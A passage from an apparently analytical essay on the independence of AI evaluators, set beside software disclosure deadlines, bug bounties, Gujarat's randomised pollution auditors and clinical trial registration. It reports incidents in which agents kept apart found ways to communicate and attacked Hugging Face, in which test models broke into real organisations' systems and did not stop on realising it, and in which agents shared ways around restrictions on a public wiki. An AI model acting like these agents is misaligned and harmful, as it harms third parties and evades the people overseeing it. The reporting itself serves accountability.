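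Evaluators rarely say, as this one does, that social pressure influenced their report about a particular failure. The motive they describe is partly public-spirited, since everyone benefits if companies keep inviting investigators, including those from other organisations. But it can soften a report as much as self-interest can. Investigators who hold back to protect future access will also have the same reason to hold back in later investigations.

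### Whether limited access was better than none

LessWrong readers argued about these terms in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a copy of the report posted there. One objected that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another wrote that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could remove what it disliked and METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's goodwill for future access and free tokens. The second critic praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms. The critic wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a US plane crash, and suggested that the law might have to require it.

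Some of the objections went too far. The first critic complained that the investigators could study only 7 to 13 July. The agreed period actually began on 26 June, though nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. Critics also noted that the investigators could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it also kept the investigators from testing what the model would have done in other circumstances.

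The complaint about the tools is harder to answer, because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. They did so because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and warned that its summaries might be too charitable. A company can influence a report through the deadline it sets and the tools it supplies, even if it doesn't edit the text.

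A LessWrong editor who recommended the report agreed that it was limited but thought it much better than having only the company's version. The report did include unflattering facts, including that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. The investigators also described the restrictions they had worked under, and the critics based most of their criticism on that description.

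This defence assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have given nobody access. If a refusal would have led officials to demand a full inquiry, the limited investigation could have left the public worse off. There is no sign that officials were about to demand one in July, so the defence is probably right about this incident. It is a weaker argument for accepting the same terms after the next one. METR has since agreed terms for placing assessors inside both OpenAI and Anthropic.

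### Irregular and its four clients

Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, depends on AI companies for income as well as access. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as clients and reports that investors valued Irregular at $450 million in September 2025.

Irregular sets exercises in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In the spring of 2026, some of its test machines had internet access they should not have had, and one of its fictional companies had the same name as a real website. Several clients' models went online and broke into the systems of real organisations.

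Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during six test runs, the earliest in April, and that neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed at the time. Anthropic found the six runs after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face on 21 July prompted it to look through 141,006 old ones. The two companies seem to have stayed silent for about three months because they did not know about the break-ins.

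Anthropic told Irregular and began notifying the three organisations on 27 July. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular told it two days later about a similar incident. The table gives the dates for all four clients. The dates when Meta and Google learned of their incidents are based on Irregular's statement that it had notified all the relevant companies in late July.

| Client | Learned of its incidents | Made them public |
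|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23–24 July, through its own review | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September |

Constantin (2026) writes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told all four companies, but Anthropic says it was the one that told Irregular.

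Anthropic and OpenAI each took about six days to go public, a reasonable time to check the facts and warn the victims. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's confirmation, which came almost as quickly. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* gave more details from unnamed sources, one of whom said the model had changed the other company's internal systems.

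Google waited at least seven weeks to confirm three incidents from May. It did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about or learned of them and published the story, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. Those steps would have helped the victims but did nothing for customers or for other evaluators whose tests might have had the same fault.

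### What Irregular said while Google was silent

By early August, reporters knew of three clients and wanted to know whether there were more. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026), published on 7 August, reports that a spokesperson replied that the investigation was ongoing and that they could not "go into further details". Irregular did not answer a follow-up question about whether it was looking for additional incidents.

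If Irregular had notified Google in late July, it already knew on 7 August that there was at least one more client, and it could have said so before the investigation ended. The unfinished investigation was still a good reason not to give a final total, since any number might have turned out to be too low.

The answer would not have helped attackers either. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported the same day that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tested.

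Client confidentiality explains the refusal better. Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published later in August, that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" out of respect for their own processes. Even an unnamed fourth client would have been easy to identify, because so few companies build models of this kind and three had already come forward.

Confidentiality does not explain Irregular's wording, however, because the company could have kept Google's secret by writing that it would not discuss clients who had not spoken publicly. Instead, it wrote that it had waited for all relevant customers, when Google had not yet commented. Readers could easily have concluded that there were no other relevant customers. Perhaps Irregular counted only the clients whose incidents it was describing, but it later told Sabin that Google's involved the same security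 issues.

Irregular, a paid evaluator for Anthropic, described the company's model more favourably than Anthropic itself did, which is another reason to suspect commercial pressure. Irregular argued that the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. But Anthropic had already reported that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and never stopped the attack for that reason.

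Irregular also had its own reputation to protect, since it had set up the faulty tests. Minimising the incident served both Irregular and its clients, so readers can't tell from the post which interest mattered more.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes security experts who found Irregular's postmortem evasive. The postmortem gave few dates and used phrases like "a handful" instead of a total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that an outside reader could not falsify anything in it. The Record also complained that the postmortem did not say whether Irregular had notified the affected organisations, but the postmortem says they had been notified.

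The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar failure at almost the same time and was more open about it. Models that it had deliberately given internet access for testing took unauthorised actions against real people and services. According to OpenAI, the institute noticed on 28 July, stopped the tests and informed OpenAI on 3 August. The institute published a report that same week. The Record notes that the report named the models, counted the incidents, gave the times of detection and promised an independent review.

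The institute had as much reason as Irregular to be embarrassed, but it does not depend on fees from the companies whose models it tests. The comparison suggests that such fees may discourage openness, but it covers only one public body and one private firm, and a government institute has a duty to the public that a contractor doesn't have. The institute also relies on companies for early access to their models, so its openness suggests that dependence on access does not always keep an evaluator quiet.

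### A discovery that needed no access

By September 2026, outside researchers had found AI agents using a German-language wiki to exchange ways around their restrictions. When moderators began deleting the pages, the agents set up backups. The edits and server logs were public, so no company could have stopped the researchers from examining them or asked to see a draft.

This freedom came with uncertainty about whose agents they were. The Next Web reports that about half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, and that much of the traffic came from Microsoft Azure, the cloud service OpenAI uses. But anyone can choose such a name, and many other organisations use Azure, so The Next Web regards these clues as suggestive but not conclusive. OpenAI's own investigators, by contrast, could say which models had taken part in the Hugging Face attack and in roughly what proportions.

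Researchers who use public evidence may still have other ties to the company and may need its cooperation to confirm their findings. But a displeased company cannot take away the evidence they have already collected.

### Epoch AI and the funding of FrontierMath

A sponsor can also require an evaluator to keep quiet about the sponsorship. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. It did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper only after that announcement.

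In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, although Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Epoch was keeping back a separate set of problems as a check.

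The immediate cause of this silence was a legal duty that Epoch had accepted while negotiating with a funder it needed, so its dependence on OpenAI probably contributed earlier, as METR's dependence did in the silent exit option. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch hid a failure. But for weeks, people impressed by the 25% score did not know that the company reporting it had paid for the test and seen many of the answers.

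The funding did not stop Epoch from later publishing a less flattering result. In April 2025 it tested OpenAI's public release of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. Epoch suggested innocent explanations for OpenAI's higher score, including that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. By then many people were watching how Epoch treated its sponsor, so withholding the lower score would have been riskier than publishing it.

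## Bug bounties and the disclosure of security flaws

METR and Irregular had to work out with each company what they could make public. People who look for security flaws in software ran into similar conflicts decades earlier and developed standing rules for handling them.

### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds that a hospital's booking system lets anyone read patients' records. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher first sends the maker a private report explaining how to reproduce the flaw. The maker acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw and writes a fix. Once customers have had time to install it, the researcher publishes the details so that customers can check whether anyone got in and other makers can look for the same mistake. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces this process to two questions: what to do about the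 flaw and whom else to inform. The finder keeps asking them until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between finders and makers.

The disclosure process depends on the maker's cooperation at every step. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let makers decide when a flaw became public. According to Google Project Zero (2019), the team that now does this work, many fixes took over six months and some never came. A researcher unwilling to keep waiting had to publish over the maker's objections, and the maker could easily see that as an attack.

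### What a deadline changes

Project Zero puts a publication date in its first message to the maker. The flaw will then become public unless somebody makes an exception, so the researcher doesn't have to decide whether to publish at the end, when gratitude or a wish not to upset a contact at the company would matter most. The maker also has less reason to feel singled out, since its competitors get the same deadline.

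In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines because AI now helps attackers find flaws quickly. Silvanovich (2026) set out Project Zero's new rule in *Policy and Disclosure*. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. The 45-day limit in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is much older, and Menke (2000) reported its introduction in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*.

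| Who reports the flaw | Time before publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | Flaws that attackers are already using or that others have made public |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Active attacks, especially serious or trivial flaws, changes to a technical standard |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | Seven days for flaws under attack; negotiated dates for software that is hard to update |

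Makers usually meet Project Zero's deadline. Between February 2015 and July 2025 the team counted 1,927 flaws. Makers fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) in a 14-day extension that Project Zero offered at the time. It published the other 60 (3%) without a fix. The count leaves out reports that makers rejected. Silvanovich's rule abolishes the extension. If makers had worked at the same speed without it, 15% of the flaws would have become public unfixed, though some makers probably used the extra two weeks only because they had them.

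Google Project Zero reports that one maker's fixes came 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team chose these examples itself, and the makers might have improved anyway. It also works for Google, which few companies would want to sue. A university group that announced its own disclosure deadline would have much less protection from lawsuits.

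Such a group can let CERT/CC publish instead. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the 45 days run from the first attempt to contact the maker, so a maker cannot extend the period by not replying. CERT/CC withholds the finder's name on request and posts the maker's response even if CERT/CC disagrees with it. It doesn't accept every case. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reported that the US government's cybersecurity agency had taken over the online system that researchers and makers use for this work.

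A deadline can still slip if the finder is free to extend it. Anthropic's policy set a limit of 90 days, but in November 2026 the company acknowledged that it had not published some serious flaws it had reported longer ago than that. It gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. They may have had too much to do. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security data vendor VulnCheck, counted 7,349 flaws on Anthropic's public list, with only 217 marked as fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) later reported 629 confirmed fixes among 5,087 flaws. By either count, most were still open. Publishing on time puts pressure on a company that has been neglecting a flaw, but it doesn't help a volunteer who lacks the time to fix one.

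Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and Silvanovich writes that negotiating over each one was becoming unmanageable. The new rule applies whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. It spares the team a lot of correspondence and removes most of the occasions on which a friendly maker could ask for a favour. Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process based on people and trust. Trust probably does help makers and finders produce better fixes, but it can also make a finder reluctant to publish, which is a reason not to let them negotiate the publication date.

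Even when a disclosure date is fixed, the public doesn't know a flaw exists until that date. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero began to name the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. Readers could then tell if the promised details were not published. The drug researchers who compared antidepressant trials with journal articles needed a similar list of trials, made before anyone knew which would be published.

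### How a bounty can buy silence

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, so the company can withhold payment from a finder who publishes. Google pays only finders who give it time to fix the problem, but it writes in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that "we buy bugs, not silence" and that it doesn't try to control which flaws researchers disclose or how. A company that requires its consent for publication even after a fix, as Anthropic does in its bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks, is also buying silence.

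Future rewards can matter more to a bounty hunter than the current one, just as they can to an evaluator who wants the next contract. Many programmes are private and admit hunters by invitation only. A hunter who publishes a flaw against a company's wishes may stop receiving invitations and never learn why.

A confidentiality rule can also silence people whom the company never pays. Programmes normally reward only the first person to report a flaw. If the rule covers everything that participants find, anyone who reports the same flaw later gets nothing and still can't publish.

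Bounty platforms run programmes on companies' behalf and offer to mediate when a bug hunter and a company disagree. But the companies pay the platforms. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues interviewed 24 hunters for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), and four of them thought these payments made mediation biased. Five others had found mediation useful, mostly for explaining a technical problem to a manager who had misunderstood it.

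### Uber's payment to two intruders

In late 2016 two men stole data on 57 million Uber passengers and drivers, including the licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers, and demanded money. Uber's bug bounty programme normally paid no more than about $10,000, but Joe Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, arranged to pay the two men $100,000 in bitcoin through it. They signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

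The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the commission about the company's security days before he learned of the new one. Uber did not tell the commission or the people whose data the men had taken. It disclosed the breach publicly a year later, under a new chief executive.

Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The two intruders pleaded guilty in 2019. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony, and he received three years' probation. His lawyers had argued that the payment protected users by helping Uber identify the men and get the data deleted, and that others at Uber knew about the payment. On appeal they also argued that the confidentiality agreement had authorised the intrusion after the fact. The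 appeals court rejected that argument in 2025 and upheld the conviction.

Most bounty hunters don't steal data and demand payment, as the two men in the Uber case did, so the case is poor evidence of how often bounties hide failures. But the payment and the agreement would have looked routine to anyone who saw only the programme's paperwork, and the secrecy lasted until Uber changed its leadership. The agreement would have been much less useful to Uber if it had let the men publish after 90 days.

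### What researchers fear and resent

In 2016 a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, surveyed more than 400 security researchers. It found that 92% generally practised some form of coordinated disclosure. But 60% said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a product's maker to disclose a flaw. Only 15% expected a reward, while 70% expected regular communication about the flaw.

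The 60% saw a possible reason for not cooperating, and some of them may have published without contacting the maker. Legal threats can therefore lead researchers to publish suddenly or to stay silent, and neither helps a company's customers. Other researchers say nothing because they can't find anyone to tell. In a 2018 survey by HackerOne, which sells reporting programmes, almost a quarter of hackers said they had failed to report a flaw because the company had no channel for reports.

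Legal fears look much less important in the study by Akgul and colleagues, who asked 159 bounty hunters to rate 54 factors that affected their work. Legal threats ranked 15th among 16 challenges. Slow or missing replies ranked first, followed by disappointing decisions, such as a company downgrading a flaw and paying less for it. But bounty hunters mostly work where a company has invited them to. Of the 24 hunters interviewed, 16 said that hunting without a safe harbour was risky and six would not consider it. The low ranking may mean that safe harbours work, and the survey did not include people whom legal threats had driven away.

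Limits on publication ranked 14th among the problems in Akgul and colleagues' survey of bug hunters. By the study's statistical model, a hunter would rate slow replies as a bigger problem than these limits about 76% of the time. The results may understate how much confidentiality bothers hunters, because most of the answers probably came from people contacted because they had a public bug report. Hunters in secretive programmes are therefore likely to be under-represented.

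Hunters also valued reading other people's reports more than being allowed to publish their own. They ranked the chance to read disclosed flaws third among 13 features of bounty platforms, but ranked a company's willingness to allow publication only 12th among 15 reasons for choosing a programme. Each hunter learns from everybody's published reports but gains little by insisting on the right to publish another. This is close to the volunteer's dilemma, so competition for hunters won't necessarily push companies to drop their confidentiality terms.

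Two interviewees said they might not report a possible flaw, to avoid an argument about whether it fell within the programme's scope. Five suspected that companies sometimes tricked hunters out of their rewards. Hunters rated reputation as one of the least important benefits of their work, though access to private programmes came fourth among platform features. If companies do influence hunters through the ranking system, it is probably because a high rank brings invitations to private programmes.

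### Reporting channels for AI flaws

A witness to an AI failure may have nowhere to send a report. Piao, Li and Woods examined the policies of 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found that 36% had no established channel. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes a 2025 proposal by Longpre and colleagues for an AI flaw-reporting system like the one in software security. It had three main parts. Researchers would file standard reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Companies would run reporting programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour. A central body would pass each report to everyone whose systems might share the flaw.

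*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting form built with advice from 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form accepts reports of any kind of flaw, requires only six answers, and can send one report to many companies and public bodies. It keeps no copy of the report and has no field for the reporter's identity. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports.

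They also compared 12 existing channels. Only three allowed anonymous reports, nine offered a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The table shows the four company channels and CERT/CC, as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026.

| Channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Route to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Security flaws in its systems | Yes | Yes |
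| Google's AI bounty | Security flaws in its systems | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Security flaws in its systems | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's content form | Harmful or prohibited output | No | No |
| CERT/CC | Security flaws in any system | Yes | Yes |

The three company channels that provide a way to publish are for security flaws, such as a leak of customers' conversations. The university group whose chatbot recommended a dangerous combination of drugs would probably have to use OpenAI's content form. The group could still publish after using that form, but the form has no deadline, no agreed time after which publication is normal, and no way to hide the group's name from the company that decides on its next credits.

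Disclosure rules are stricter for jailbreaks than for software flaws. The confidentiality terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticised apply to special bounties for jailbreaks, and Anthropic's bounty was still open only to invited researchers when Longpre and colleagues described it. So Anthropic gives the makers of other software 30 days before it publishes a serious flaw, but sets no date after which its own invited testers may describe one in Claude. Publishing a jailbreak can be more dangerous than publishing a software flaw because the jailbreak may also work on other models. That is a reason to set a longer deadline or leave out the details, but a weak reason to require consent indefinitely.

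OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* says the company generally won't take part in bounty programmes when it reports flaws to others. Whatever the reason, a finder who declines a reward also avoids the conditions that come with it, though OpenAI can afford to decline more easily than a graduate student can.

The scope of a programme also determines who gets legal protection, since a safe harbour normally covers only people who follow the programme's rules. Google distinguishes four kinds of attack that use prompts (the instructions people give a model). Its bounty covers three of them, and it sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. A researcher who doesn't know which category a finding belongs to can't be sure of being protected.

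Even keeping evidence of some failures is risky. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, a witness who saves one to attach to a report may be committing a crime. Few of the 12 channels give guidance about this. The FLARE-AI form asks about such material at the start and directs the witness to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

### Flaws that don't behave like software bugs

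A programmer can often stop an attack on software by changing a few lines of code. Many failures in AI models have no clear point at which they count as fixed. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 3% of conversations and retraining reduces this to 1%, the company can reasonably claim progress, even though the researcher can reasonably say the flaw is still there. A researcher who has agreed to wait for a fix before disclosing the flaw might therefore wait indefinitely.

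Silvanovich's rule suits this situation well because publication depends only on the date. The university group could give OpenAI 45 days and then publish the 3%, along with whatever new figure the company had reached. The group would need to save the conversations and the model's version number, since the company can change a model without notice and outsiders may then be unable to reproduce the failure.

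One flaw can also affect several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so the researcher has to contact each company through a different form. Telling only one company leaves the others' users exposed, but waiting for all of them to fix the flaw means the slowest determines the disclosure date. If each of five companies independently has an 80% chance of fixing the flaw within 90 days, the chance that all five will be ready is only 33%. A common deadline prevents one company from delaying disclosure, but some users will probably be unprotected when it arrives.

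Companies may also deny that a behaviour is a flaw. If a maker says that a report isn't a security problem or that it won't fix it, Project Zero publishes the details with its own assessment of the maker's response. A maker that calls a flaw harmless has given up the main argument for keeping it secret. Project Zero says this policy has made companies assess its reports much more carefully.

AI researchers could apply the same rule to a chatbot's bad medical advice or to a model that performs worse than its maker claims. Applying it to a jailbreak that helped people build weapons would be reckless, because the company's opinion doesn't change what a criminal could do with the jailbreak. In that case a researcher could follow CERT/CC's practice and publish a short notice that includes the company's disagreement but leaves out the method.

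### When delay protects users

The case for delay is that publishing a flaw before a fix exists tells attackers about it while users can do little to protect themselves. CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation, and argues that announcing flaws needlessly, when nobody seems to be exploiting them, may not serve public safety. The makers Silvanovich consulted also worried that a strict deadline might lead them to fix Project Zero's reports before more serious ones from other people, and that makers who couldn't meet it might stop trying.

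These are good arguments for giving makers some time, and for shortening deadlines in stages, as Project Zero is doing. They are weaker for long delays, because secrecy protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Anthropic reports that different finders increasingly discover the same flaws, now that many people have similar AI models. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic's Mythos model. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so Project Zero no longer waits an extra 30 days after a fix appears.

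Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helped attackers, because they would still need a lot of skill and work to turn a report into an attack. AI has reduced that work, which makes this defence of disclosure deadlines less convincing. The argument never applied well to jailbreaks, since some are text that a reader could copy. A researcher can still tell the public that a jailbreak exists, which models it affects, how serious it is and how long the company has known, without printing anything that would help someone use it.

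Many AI failures don't involve an attacker. Patients who ask the university group's chatbot about their medicines are already in danger, and keeping the failure secret doesn't protect them. A short delay gives OpenAI a chance to check the result and perhaps fix the problem before anyone else is hurt. After that, only the company benefits from secrecy, since patients who know about the problem can ask a pharmacist instead.

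## What happened where reporting rules were changed

Google's Project Zero gives every software maker a deadline, so nobody knows how quickly they would have fixed the same flaws without one. Measuring a rule's effect requires applying it to some companies and leaving others under the old rule, as the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat did with its factory auditors in 2009.

### Auditors whom the factory could not choose

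Since 1996, many of Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the regulator. In principle, auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences. But the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the reports were unreliable (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although an honest one cost about 40,000 to carry out at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

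The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them, chosen at random, had a different system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the readings.
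- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system. The table shows how often particle levels in boiler smoke were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Colleges' readings just below the limit |
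|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system reported only 7% of these readings as above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The reform therefore didn't require replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. An AI evaluator who softens a report for a paying client might be candid under a different contract.

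Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average, though the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator usually responded mildly to readings slightly above the limit, but when readings were more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or had its power cut off in more than 70% of cases. If the regulator had not been willing to do that, more accurate reports might not have reduced pollution.

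### Which part of the reform worked

Every factory in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. A flat fee would not stop a factory from looking for a lenient auditor if it could still choose one, and a randomly assigned auditor could collect the fee and invent the readings if nobody checked them.

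Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at factories under the new system just as the accuracy bonus began, with no such jump elsewhere. At factories under the old system, auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate. But neither comparison was randomized, so something other than the bonus or the checks could explain the results.

A reform in Italy gives better evidence on the choice of examiner. Mayors used to pick the auditors who oversaw their towns' budgets. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw but added no spot checks or accuracy bonuses. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that had switched with towns that had not. After the switch, budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, mostly because towns collected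 more property tax.

However, the draw changed more than how auditors were selected. Mayors had reappointed 57% of auditors for a second term, and the draw almost ended reappointment. Finances improved more in towns whose last auditor had been in a first term and could still have hoped for a second, which suggests that auditors had been lenient to keep the job. The draw also brought almost 14,000 new auditors into the system. The study measured towns' finances, which are only indirect evidence of what auditors were willing to report.

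The effects were larger where auditors had more expertise, according to a later summary of Vannutelli's study. This could be a serious problem in AI, where few organisations know how to test the most advanced models. Choosing at random from all willing evaluators would weaken their ties to the company, but it might also select one who doesn't know where to look for failures.

Gujarat's audits were also unusually bad before the change. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a "disingenuous" baseline, because anyone could have predicted that independent auditors would do better than ones the factories hired. The objection is a good reason not to expect an 80% improvement elsewhere, though it doesn't make the result wrong. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators routinely invent readings, and an evaluator who only chooses gentler words has less room to improve.

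Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns them, so officials can't favour anyone. The new rules also require checks on auditors' work, and J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes the rules as part of what the experiment had tested. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the experimental version cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, but they warned that the people doing the checks might eventually collude with the auditors. Reforms can also lose political support, as in Italy, where large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committees in 2019.

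### Trials registered before anyone knew the results

An independent examiner can still leave a disappointing result unpublished or emphasise a more flattering one. Registration limits this discretion. Before the results are known, researchers enter the trial in a public register and name its primary outcome, the measure they will use to judge the treatment. The main American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000.

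Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's heart institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). All of the later trials were registered before publication, while none of the earlier ones were.

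Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall in positive results. The share of trials using placebos barely changed, from 60% to 64%, which suggests that later trials were not more likely to compare new drugs with effective treatments instead. Industry had not withdrawn either, since companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. Journals' preference for positive results would not explain the fall, because it would favor more positive results, not fewer.

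The paper's best evidence that registration lowered the success rate is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, close to the old rate of 57%. The range depends on whether the 12 include the two trials that succeeded on their main measure.

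The comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Perhaps the most effective heart drugs had already been found, and better ordinary care may have left less for a new drug to improve. According to the start dates Kaplan and Irvin list, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so registration came too late to affect their original plans and could only have restricted what researchers reported at the end.

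*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 very large trials from many areas of medicine, and 33 of them (about 28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. So 8% is not the normal success rate for large registered trials, and the drop in heart trials is a poor guide to how much registration would change the published results of AI evaluations.

### Whether registration reduces a sponsor's advantage

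*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded and in one of the three with other funding. Across all the antidepressants and antipsychotics in the study, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own maker sponsored the trial.

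Most of the sponsor's advantage came from leaving some trials unpublished. It shrank when Oostrom added the results of unpublished trials, and differences in doses, patients and length of treatment explained little of it. In 2005 leading medical journals began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered in advance. The sponsor's advantage was significantly smaller after that, and it was also smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones.

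Registration may not deserve all the credit, because other rules and attitudes about openness changed in the same years. But a separate finding fits the explanation that registration helped. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, found suspiciously many unregistered drug trials whose results only just reached statistical significance. Researchers would produce this pattern if they chose among several analyses or dropped trials that narrowly missed significance.

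The journals could enforce their rule by refusing trials that broke it, because publication in a respected journal helps a company sell a drug. A similar refusal by academic conferences would have less effect on AI companies, which can announce evaluations on their own websites.

### Registered trials with no results

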